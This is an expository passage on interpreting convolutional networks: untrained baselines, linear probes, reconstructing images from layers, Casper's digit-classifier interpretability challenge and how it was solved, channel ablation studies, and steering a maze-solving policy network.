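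Gavrikov and Keuper tried random filters in deeper, more recent networks. They froze the filters at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, this cost some designs only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, but others lost at least 16. The designs with small losses follow their filters with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring positions. With x for the input, w(j) for the random filters, v(j) for the mixing weights and ∗ for sliding a filter over the input,

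Σ v(j) · (w(j) ∗ x) = (Σ v(j) · w(j)) ∗ x

Mixing the channels has the same effect as applying a single filter mixed from the random ones. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so nine independent random filters can be combined to make any other 3×3 filter, including an exact edge filter.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on ResNet-20, a fairly small network, by giving each layer 128 times as many random filters and mixing the results directly.

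| Dataset | Ordinary training | Frozen random filters, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.60% | 91.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.84% | 61.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.65% | 93.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.36% | 96.34% |

The frozen network still learns filters by mixing its fixed ones, so this result doesn't show that a classifier can do without learned filters. The cat-and-dog network has no 1×1 convolutions to do the mixing, so freezing all five of its convolutional layers would probably hurt its accuracy. Edge filters also seem to be better building blocks than random ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) reports that they perform better in networks that use only 16 fixed filters.

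### Plotting an untrained copy

Anyone who wants to attribute the edges in a plot to training should first run the same photograph through an untrained copy of the network. This takes little work, because the program only has to rebuild the layers, leave the weights at their random starting values and colour the channels the same way. Several copies are better than one, since each random start gives different filters. A stricter test is to shuffle the trained and untrained plots and ask someone who hasn't seen them to tell which are which.

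The demonstration from Imperial College London includes the untrained network for comparison. It starts at epoch 0, when the weights are random and accuracy is 10%, and visitors can watch the plots for a digit change as they step through training.

Chollet's "diagonal edge detector" shows why comparing with an untrained network matters. Among 32 random filters, a few would probably respond more strongly to diagonal edges than to other edges. To attribute the detector to training, one would have to show that the trained layer contains more such filters than an untrained one, or that they respond more selectively.

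Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but it can't learn what distinguishes the classes. If its channel plots look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, training may have shaped the filters, but the labels made no visible difference to the plots.

Another common claim is that early layers resemble V1, the first visual area of the brain's cortex. Leutenegger (2026) tested this in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* by comparing trained and untrained versions of a network with three convolutional layers to brain scans of three people. With pictures at the size used in training, the two versions matched V1 about equally well, with correlations of 0.046 (trained) and 0.045 (untrained). The untrained network did better on larger pictures,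 but Leutenegger has since noted that this result depends on how one analyses the data. A single brightness value per picture matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, so this measure provides little evidence about edge detection.

### Reading the class from each layer

Untrained networks also help to test Chollet's claim that activations lose visual detail and gain class information with depth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how easily a simple classifier can read the class from each layer. They used a small digit network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. At each step, they trained a linear probe that computes

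class scores = softmax(W · h + b)

where h contains the activations at that point, and W and b belong only to the probe. The network's own weights stay the same.

In the untrained network, the probes' error on test digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, because it gives the probe new quantities to combine. Before ReLU, a probe on the convolution's output is equivalent to a probe on the pixels, just as two convolutions in a row are equivalent to one. After training, the error fell at every step except one, where it rose slightly.

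So an improvement with depth is not in itself a sign of learning. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports an extreme case in small fully connected networks on artificial data, where the probes were perfect before training and remained so throughout.

Photographs leave more room for improvement. Alain and Bengio also tested a trained ResNet-50, a much larger network, on photographs in a thousand classes. They averaged each channel to one number to keep the probes small.

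| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error at the start | Probe error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 3 | 99% | – |
| First group of blocks | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Second group | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Third group | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Fourth group | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The deeper probes take more numbers as input, which could explain part of the trend but not all of it, because the error also falls within each group, where the number of channels stays the same. In the third group it drops by 26 percentage points. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found the same trend in ResNet-152, where accuracy on 300 classes rose almost linearly and peaked only at the end. Neither experiment included an untrained copy of these large networks.

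The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares trained and untrained versions of a small network that tells cats from cars. It reduces each picture to the network's 16 channel averages and places it on a flat map, with similar pictures close together. After training, a picture's nearest neighbour on the map belonged to the same class 78% of the time, compared with about 62% before. The textbook reports no visible structure in the untrained map, but guessing would give only 50% if the classes are equally large, so the map probably contained some class information, though not enough to see.

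The web page *How Neural Networks Learn to See*, by amaljithkuttamath, uses the same kind of map for a small clothing classifier. All ten classes overlap in the map of the first layer, and the page concludes that this layer carries almost no information about the class. That conclusion is doubtful, because reducing thousands of activations to two coordinates can hide differences that a probe would find, and a linear classifier does well on digits even from raw pixels. A probe on the same layer would settle whether the class information is there.

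Alain and Bengio conclude that networks produce representations that are convenient for computation, and that this is different from having more information. Their wording is better than Chollet's for the part of his claim about class information.

### Rebuilding the photograph from a layer

One can test how much visual detail a layer keeps by trying to reconstruct the photograph from the layer's activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this for AlexNet in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, training a separate network for each layer. They trained each network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. If several photographs fit the same activations, the output with the lowest expected error is their average, so the reconstruction is blurred wherever the activations don't determine the details.

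Reconstructions from all five convolutional layers looked very similar to the original image, though fine details gradually disappeared with depth. After pooling, the fifth layer has 256 channels of only 6×6 values. A person looking at a plot of one channel sees 36 coarse squares, but the reconstruction network uses all 9,216 values at once, so it can use features spread over many channels that are hard to see in individual plots.

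The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but reconstructions from the thousand class scores still showed the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

Some of this could come from the reconstruction network itself, because it has also learned what photographs usually look like. When Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a similar network on features computed from greyscale pictures, it often coloured the sky and grass correctly. To test this, they changed the colour of a red apple in one photograph to green and blue. The reconstructions from AlexNet's class scores had the right colour, which the reconstruction network couldn't have inferred from the apple's shape.

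They also measured how much detail AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify, by training AlexNet's own weights to improve the reconstructions. The photograph could then be reconstructed almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly all of the photograph's detail, and much of what the ordinary AlexNet loses is lost because its classification training did not require the layer to keep it.

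What can be reconstructed from a layer also depends on the method. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, searched for an image that produces nearly the same activations as the original. It also found photographically faithful images in all the convolutional layers, although they became fuzzier with depth. But Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that its reconstructions from the higher layers completely lose the colours and positions that their own keep. Failing to reconstruct a detail is therefore weak evidence that the layer has lost it.

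Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that rebuilding whole images mixes up the effects of all the layers before the one being studied. They instead tried to recover the patch under a filter from the layer's output at that position. Excluding 1×1 convolutions, the recoverable share of the variation fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last in seven of nine large networks, including AlexNet. How strongly a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones had different effects in different architectures, so training doesn't seem to discard detail in the same way in all of them.

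Their low figures are consistent with the good reconstructions from AlexNet. In the second layer of the cat-and-dog network, each patch has 288 values but produces only 64 outputs, so the outputs at one position can't always determine the patch. But the patches overlap, and the whole layer turns 253,472 values into 484,416, so the outputs at neighbouring positions may supply the missing information.

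### From AlexNet to a small classifier

The fifth layer of the cat-and-dog network outputs enough numbers to encode a recognisable photograph. It outputs 25,088, well over twice as many as AlexNet's fifth layer does after pooling. Its blotchy 7×7 plots are therefore poor evidence that the layer has discarded the cat's appearance. The layer must lose some detail, but the plots don't show what it loses.

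Training could make the small network lose more information about the image than AlexNet does. AlexNet has to tell a thousand classes apart, and colour helps with many of them. Colour and background may be less useful to a network that only separates cats from dogs.

The results from AlexNet's top layers probably don't apply to the cat-and-dog network at all. AlexNet's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position in the grid, so they can preserve information about where something was. The cat-and-dog network averages each channel, which discards most information about position, and its single score can't encode a cat's colour and location as well as its class.

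A straightforward way to test the fifth layer directly would be to train a reconstruction network on its activations, using many more photographs than the original 2,000. These wouldn't need labels, because the target is the photograph itself. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the classifier would show whether training had removed detail that random filters keep.

### What remains of "edges first, concepts later"

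Plots of early layers usually show edges, but so would plots of an untrained network, so edges alone are not evidence of learning. Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks gives better evidence about the order in which features appear. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) did this with a vision transformer, which uses a different kind of layer. A probe for object boundaries scored 0.739 out of 1 at layer 3, up from 0.527 at layer 0. A probe for distance from the camera was hardly better at layer 3 than the same probe on an untrained network, and did best in layers 5 to 8. This supports the idea that edges come before more complex properties, though the evidence does not come from a small convolutional classifier.

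The probes support a narrower claim than "concepts later", which is that the class becomes easier to read with depth. They don't show that any layer of the cat-and-dog network represents ears or eyes, which would require probes trained on photographs with those parts labelled. The reconstructions also suggest that abstraction and visual detail aren't opposites, because AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer is useful for classification and still retains most of what the photograph looked like.

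## A digit classifier with a secret labelling rule

Probes and reconstructions show what a computer can read from a layer, but not which rule the network follows. For cats and dogs, nobody could write down the correct rule to check an interpretation against. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper looks back on a contest that avoided this problem. In February 2023 Casper, a researcher at MIT, invented a labelling rule for handwritten digits, trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and published the network but not the rule. Contestants had to work out the rule and explain how the network implements it.

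Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle that spring, and Casper confirmed their answer. Heimersheim wrote it up under the name StefanHex (2023) in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

### Ordinary digits, unusual labels

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, white on black and 28×28 pixels. Casper's rule labelled about half of them 0 and the rest 1, regardless of which digit the writer had meant. After training on 50,000 pictures, the network labelled 95.58% of the test pictures correctly. Casper considered the errors part of the challenge, because networks in practical use rarely follow a neat rule exactly.

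Contestants could download the digits but not the true labels, so they could compare their guesses only with the network's outputs. Casper also told them the rule fits into one sentence and gave them a clue image, a handwritten 1 from the dataset.

The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU, dropout (which sets random activations to zero, only during training) and pooling. Together they produce 400 numbers, which go into a fully connected layer of 200 neurons. After another ReLU, the last layer combines the 200 outputs into two scores, one per class.

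### From 200 neurons to two numbers

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backwards from the scores. The network chooses the class with the higher score, so only the difference between the two matters. The last layer has two weights for each neuron k, and subtracting one from the other gives a single weight d(k):

score for class 1 − score for class 0 = constant + Σ d(k) · a(k)

Here a(k) is the neuron's activation. They next examined how the 200 activations vary from picture to picture. Each picture corresponds to a point in a 200-dimensional space, which can't be drawn directly, so they used principal component analysis to plot the points in two dimensions.

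The method first subtracts the average activations m from each picture's activations h. It then finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the points are most spread out, meaning that v · (h − m) has the largest variance. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first. A picture's positions along the two components are its coordinates on the map.

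Five made-up pictures and two neurons, A and B, are enough to show what the map can reveal.

| Picture | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

No picture activates both neurons. Up to a constant factor and a shift, the first component is the difference A − B, with 78% of the variance, and the second is the sum A + B, with the other 22%. With the difference plotted horizontally and the sum vertically, the five points form a V. Picture 1 is at the corner, pictures 2 and 3 are on the right arm, and pictures 4 and 5 are on the left.

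The map of the real network also showed a clear V. Its two components captured about 90% of the variance, and the pictures the network put in class 0 were all near the corner. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it could have missed a direction that varies little but decides the class. Colouring the points by label showed that this hadn't happened.

In the made-up example, each arm of the V corresponds to one neuron, while each component is a mixture of the two neurons. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn likewise concluded that the arms mattered more than the components, and they estimated each arm's direction with a simple line fit.

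### Finding the template

To learn what the arms stood for, they first used feature visualisation on the directions in the map, but the result was not very clear. They then made one artificial image for each of the 200 neurons. Many of these images showed a rough 1, in either positive or negative values. The neurons with these images contributed most to the two arms, those with positive 1s to the right arm and those with negative 1s to the left.

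This suggested placing the clue image on the map, where it was further out along the right arm than any other picture. The furthest picture along the left arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't help. But when they inverted the clue, swapping black and white, the inverted image fell exactly along the left arm.

They still needed a formula, and found it by trial and error. For each candidate, they plotted a histogram to see whether it separated the two classes, and compared its values with the first principal component. The comparison was useful because it showed whether a small change to the formula had brought it closer to what the network computes. The best candidate was

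s = Σ x · (t − 0.5)

where x is a pixel of the picture, t is the same pixel of the clue, and the sum runs over all 784 pixels. The picture belongs to class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 if it is higher or lower. (One sentence in the published summary puts all the pictures in class 0, but this is a slip.) About 17,000 pictures are in class 1 because they resemble the clue, about 14,000 because they resemble its inverse, and the remaining 29,000 or so are in class 0.

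### Why two different formulas agree

Casper's actual rule uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of a picture and those of the clue. Small and large distances give class 1, and medium distances give class 0. This looks unlike the recovered formula, but if every pixel of the clue is either 0 or 1, then

distance = number of white pixels in the clue − 2s

as long as the picture's pixels are also on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rules then differ only in where they put the limits. The real clue has some grey pixels along its edges, so the match isn't perfect.

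The limits on s are so large because the picture's pixels run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limits would be about −68 and −30. Here are three made-up digits, with a clue with 65 white pixels.

| Digit | White pixels on the clue's stroke | White pixels elsewhere | s | Distance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the clue | 60 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| Ordinary 7 | 15 | 95 | −40 | 145 | 0 |
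| Thick 0 | 10 | 150 | −70 | 205 | 1 |

Each white pixel on the clue's stroke adds 0.5 to s, and each white pixel elsewhere subtracts 0.5. A picture with a lot of white outside the stroke can therefore be close to the inverted clue by this measure, even if it looks nothing like it. This explains why the furthest picture on the left arm was a 0. The formula also puts an all-black picture in class 1, because its s is 0. Running a black picture through the network would be a quick test of whether the neurons on the right arm require a picture of a 1, though the network may behave unpredictably on a picture so unlike its training data.

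The recovered rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of the pictures, compared with about 52% for always guessing class 1. Even Casper's own rule agrees with the network only when the network is right, which was 95.58% of the time on the test pictures, so a perfect match was not the goal. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the network's errors could plausibly explain the remaining disagreement.

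The network needs its ReLU to implement such a rule. A single limit on s can separate high values from low ones, but it can't separate medium values from both. Two units can:

max(0, s + 30) + max(0, −68 − s)

For the three digits in the table, this gives 55, 0 and 2, so anything above zero is class 1. The real network spreads this computation over many neurons, but the principle seems to be the same. All the neurons that matter push towards class 1, and the network predicts class 0 when none of them responds strongly.

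### Switching neurons off

A rule that predicts the labels may not describe how the network produces them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 neurons detect similarity to the clue, 31 detect similarity to its inverse, and the other 121 are useless. They tested this by ablation, replacing a group's activations with a neutral value and checking which labels changed.

They first tried zero as the neutral value, which put almost every picture in class 1. Their explanation is that the detectors for the inverse have a resting value below zero. As a made-up example, suppose a neuron normally outputs −2 and rises to 1 when it detects something, and the difference between the class scores is 1 plus its activation.

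| Activation | Score difference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −2, at rest | −1 | 0 |
| 1, when detecting | 2 | 1 |
| 0, in place of the real value | 1 | 1 for every picture |
| −2, in place of the real value | −1 | 0 for every picture |

Setting this neuron to zero partly switches it on. Setting it to its average can be just as misleading. If the neuron responds to half of the pictures, its average is −0.5, and every picture still gets the label 1.

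The explanation doesn't quite fit the published description of the network, which places a ReLU between the 200 neurons and the scores. Activations can't be negative after the ReLU, and a negative value before it has the same effect on the scores as zero. Some detail of the network or the ablation probably differs from the description.

For the second attempt, they replaced each activation with that neuron's lowest value across the dataset. This time the results matched the hypothesis.

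| Neurons ablated | Pictures closer to the clue | Pictures closer to its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 48 detectors for the clue | Agreement falls to about 50% | Almost no change |
| 31 detectors for the inverse | Almost no change | Agreement falls to about 50% |
| Both groups | Labels no longer reliable | Labels no longer reliable |

Agreement here means the share of pictures that keep the network's original label. It probably stops at 50% because the ablated network puts every picture in class 0, which is right for about half of them.

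The minimum is a sensible neutral value only for neurons whose output rises when they detect something. If a neuron's output falls instead, the minimum would be its strongest signal. Setting dozens of neurons to their minimum at once may also produce a combination that no real picture causes, and the network's response to it might be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Swapping activations between pictures

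Another way to ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with the one it had for a different picture, so that each individual replacement is a value the neuron really produces. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) turns this idea into a general test. If a hypothesis implies that two pictures should be interchangeable for some part of the network, swapping that part's activations between them should hardly affect the output.

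Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made every activation swap that their hypothesis allowed, in all 200 neurons at once. Each of the 121 useless neurons received its activation from a random picture. If the current picture shouldn't activate a clue detector, the detector received its activation from another picture that shouldn't activate it either. If the current picture should activate it, the replacement came from a picture with nearly the same s. They treated the detectors for the inverse the same way.

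They repeated the test with different definitions of "nearly the same", from a difference of 0.01% to one of 10%. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same, with the share falling below 93% only when the permitted difference exceeded 1%. This is strong evidence that s accounts for most of what the 200 neurons contribute to the labels. Assigning the neurons to the three groups at random would strengthen it further by showing how many labels stay the same under a wrong hypothesis.

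The test covers only the fully connected part of the network. It starts with activations that the convolutional layers helped to produce, so it doesn't show how those layers extract the information the detectors use.

### What channel plots could have added

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't report using channel plots, so their success isn't evidence that such plots would have failed. But there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could have found the rule by looking at the channels.

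The rule depends on where the white pixels are, but a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position. For example, if the clue is a vertical line in the third column, we can compare two pictures.

```
clue            picture P       picture Q

0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0
```

P has an s of 1.5 and Q has an s of −1.5, but in a first-layer channel they produce the same pattern, shifted by one column (apart from any effects at the border). No channel needs to be bright for P and dark for Q. The fully connected layer can tell them apart because it has a separate weight for each position in each channel, so the network most likely stores the template there.

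Each position also covers too little of the picture. The 400 numbers after the last pooling step could be 16 channels of 5×5 values, from 3×3 filters without padding, or 25 channels of 4×4 values, from 5×5 filters. Assuming pooling in two-by-two blocks, each value would depend on a region 10 pixels wide in the first case and 16 in the second. Digits are usually about 20 pixels tall, so neither region covers a whole digit. One pixel can change s by at most 0.5, and the limits for class 0 are about 37 apart, so the label normally depends on many small contributions from all over the picture.

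Plots of the convolutional layers' outputs would probably have shown edges and blurred copies of the strokes, much as in other digit networks. Even if a viewer had correctly identified a loop detector, it would have wrongly suggested that the network recognised digits.

The plots could be more useful in combination with the weights of the fully connected layer. Before ReLU, the activation of one of the 200 neurons is

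b + Σ W(i, j, c) · x(i, j, c)

where x(i, j, c) is the value at row i and column j of channel c after the last pooling step, W is the neuron's weight for it and b is the bias. A program could multiply each channel plot by the matching grid of weights and draw the products. For a neuron that detects the clue, the products summed over the channels should be mostly positive along the clue's stroke and negative elsewhere. This would show how the channels contribute to the comparison with the template, if the coarse grids keep enough detail to make the stroke visible.

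### How much the contest proves

Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers in this field often choose networks and tasks that suit their methods, but here they could not choose either. He found the swapping test the most convincing evidence.

He also regrets publishing the clue image. One person found the rule by experimenting with the network, without examining its internals. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue. The artificial images support this, since they showed 1s and inverted 1s without its help. But the solvers also used the clue to identify the arms of the V and to write the formula, so the contest doesn't show how close they would have come without it.

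The kind of rule may also have made the puzzle easier to solve. Casper's rule compares a picture with a template, and feature visualisation produces pictures, so it can show the template directly if a neuron stores it. A rule based on the number of closed loops, for example, would have no single template to show. We can't tell from one solved puzzle how well the same methods would work on rules of that kind.

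Casper doesn't think the puzzle was too easy. It took the two researchers about 24 working hours to find the basic solution, and several other people who contacted him had got stuck.

His second puzzle went less well. It used a small transformer, a different type of network, trained to label pairs of whole numbers by another secret rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out most of how it arrived at its labels, and about 94% of the labels stayed the same in a similar swapping test. But they couldn't recover the rule. They argued that the network had never learned it, and had largely memorised its training examples and filled the gaps between them. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He sees it as a reason to expect only limited progress from attempts to explain larger networks in full, because even a good explanation of a network may not contain the rule behind its training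 labels.

He considers both puzzles toys and wants future tests to be more realistic. A commenter on his post disagreed because small puzzles need few resources and let researchers study one difficulty at a time. Both kinds of test have continued. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a follow-up contest on larger image classifiers ended in March 2024 with four successful entries. Contestants had to help people discover trojans, hidden triggers planted in a network to make it give a wrong label. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers monthly puzzles about small networks, with tasks such as finding the largest number in a list.

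## Experiments that change or remove channels

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation of the digit puzzle by overwriting neurons and checking which labels changed. Researchers can do the same to a whole channel to test an interpretation of its plot. If a channel that is bright on frogs helps a network to recognise frogs, setting the channel to zero should make the network worse at recognising them. Such predictions have had mixed results in photo classifiers and better results in networks that play simple board games, where a bright square in a plot can stand for an object on the board.

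### Removing channels one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018) removed channels from an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network has 2,816 channels and roughly five times as many filter weights as the cat-and-dog network.

They first scored each channel for how strongly it favours one class. For every test picture, they averaged the channel's activations to a single number, and then averaged these numbers within each class. With μ(max) for the highest class average and μ(rest) for the mean over the other classes,

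selectivity = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

A channel that averages 3 on frogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A channel that responds only to frogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0. Multiplying the channel by 10 leaves the score unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of activations doesn't matter here. But the score does not depend on where the activations are. A bright spot on the frog's eye can give the same score as a faint glow over the whole pond, so the experiment tests only whether a channel is brighter for one class, not what its plotted pattern means.

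Morcos and colleagues then set each channel to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on the test pictures rose. They used zero rather than the channel's average because the average did more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, on a scale from −1 (the more selective channel always mattered less) to 1 (it always mattered more).

Depth explains some of the negative correlation. Channels in early layers are less selective, and removing one does more harm, so combining all the layers lowers the correlation. When the researchers analyzed each layer separately, the early layers still showed a negative relationship and the later ones showed none. In ResNet-50, the much larger photo classifier, selective channels also mattered no more than the others.

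Morcos and colleagues conclude that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, which is an important restriction. An edge detector in an early layer should have low class selectivity, because frogs and cars both have edges, but removing it should lower accuracy, because every later layer depends on it. The negative correlation in the early layers is therefore compatible with the usual interpretation of early plots. The result is more of a problem for anyone who sees that a late channel is bright for one class and assumes that the network relies on it.

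How much a single channel matters also depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with different random starts and learning rates, and removed more and more channels from each. The five networks that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Networks trained on partly shuffled labels lost it faster still. Two networks could have equally convincing channel plots but differ a lot in how much they rely on single channels.

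### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage. They used larger networks than the CIFAR-10 one, including a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. One channel in its fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses come to about 0.1 points. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

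For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops, one per class, will tend to look big even for an unimportant channel. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of channels. The worst drops were smaller for the mixtures, which suggests that individual channels specialise.

The more selective a channel was for one class, the more its removal tended to hurt the worst-affected class. Given a channel's selectivity for each class, a simple classifier correctly predicted which of the 365 classes would be worst affected 38% of the time, on copies of the network it had not been trained on.

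Removing several channels together did more harm. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the channel whose removal hurt a chosen class most. After five removals the class had lost about 28 points on average, and after ten it had lost more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference. Some of the gap arises because they chose the channels for their effect on that class.

With only two classes, a loss on one class affects overall accuracy far more than it would with many classes, but a gain on the other class can still hide it. If a channel of the cat-and-dog network pushes the score towards "cat", removing it should make the network mislabel some cats it had labelled correctly, and correctly label some dogs it had mislabelled. Accuracy could fall from 84% to 74% on cats and rise from 84% to 92% on dogs, and overall accuracy would drop by only one point. Anyone who removes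 channels from a small classifier should therefore report accuracy for each class.

The two papers are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. A channel that is bright for beds can matter for bedrooms and youth hostels but little for most other classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

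### Training against selectivity

Removing one channel can also be misleading when another channel detects the same thing. Suppose channels A and B both respond to beds, and the next layer needs only one of them to exceed a threshold. Removing either one alone changes nothing, although the network depends on detecting beds. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful*, and also point out that removing a channel from a trained network shows how the loss affects that network, but not whether a network has to learn such channels at all.

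They therefore changed the training. Ordinary training minimises the classification error, and they minimised

classification error − α · (average selectivity of the channels)

With α below zero, selective channels add to the total, so training suppresses them. With α above zero, training encourages them.

| Network and pictures | Average selectivity | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Cut from 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
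| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Cut from 0.35 to 0.12 | No measurable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | About 2% lower |
| Network similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | About 1% lower |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to about 25%. Dead channels were more common in some of these networks, but further checks ruled them out as the cause.

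The less selective networks might merely have moved the selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels, which the formula doesn't measure. In an earlier example, whiskers and wheels both affected channels A and B, but A + B responded only to whiskers and A − B only to wheels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective, so the training had not simply moved the selectivity into combinations, although the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

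This is good evidence that a classifier can work well with few channels that favour a single class. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, which do learn such channels and may rely on them even if they could have learned to work without them. For an ordinary network, the losses on bedrooms and waterfalls are more informative.

Selectivity may also matter in ways that final accuracy doesn't measure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training pictures. A follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, summarised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), found that less selective networks were more robust to corrupted pictures.

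None of these experiments tests the names people give channels after looking at plots, such as "ear detector". To test such a name, someone has to change the plotted pattern itself and predict what the network will do.

### Cheese in a maze

The best examples of such predictions come from networks that play games on a grid. These networks choose moves rather than classify images, but they contain ordinary convolutional layers, and researchers could both interpret their channel plots and test the interpretations.

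Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network takes a 64×64 colour picture of a maze containing a piece of cheese and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent (the piece that the network moves) sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

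About halfway through the network, a layer outputs 128 channels of 16×16 values. Mini and colleagues plotted the channels for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In channel 55, the positive activations moved with the cheese. They checked all 128 channels and found 11 that did this.

These plots are better evidence than a bright patch over a cat's eye, because only the cheese changed between versions of the maze. If a channel's brightest square fell at random, it would land on the cheese in three versions about once in 17 million attempts. But the plots alone don't show that the network uses these channels to choose its moves.

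To test this, the researchers used the swapping method of Chan and colleagues. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect the network's moves only by encoding the cheese's position, a swap between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the researchers checked the most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

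The channels must therefore also carry other information, or the second figure would be close to zero. A further test on 30 mazes, which measured the average change in the move probabilities over every open square, makes this clearer.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

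Only swaps of the cheese channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese could be anywhere, as the hypothesis predicts. However, a swap that kept the cheese in place still produced 70% of the change. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues also tried to create a false piece of cheese. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. In many mazes, the agent ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to the edited activation.

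Editing the channel is a stronger test than removing it. Removal can show that a channel matters, but some damage is consistent with many interpretations of what the channel does. The edit tests the specific claim that a bright square means "cheese here", which we can use to predict where the agent will go.

Redirecting the agent did not always work. It was harder in larger mazes and when the target was far from the agent's usual route to the top right corner. The agent sometimes ignored the false cheese, as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Mini and colleagues also chose the value +5.5 by trying several values on one maze, so it is partly tuned to get a result.

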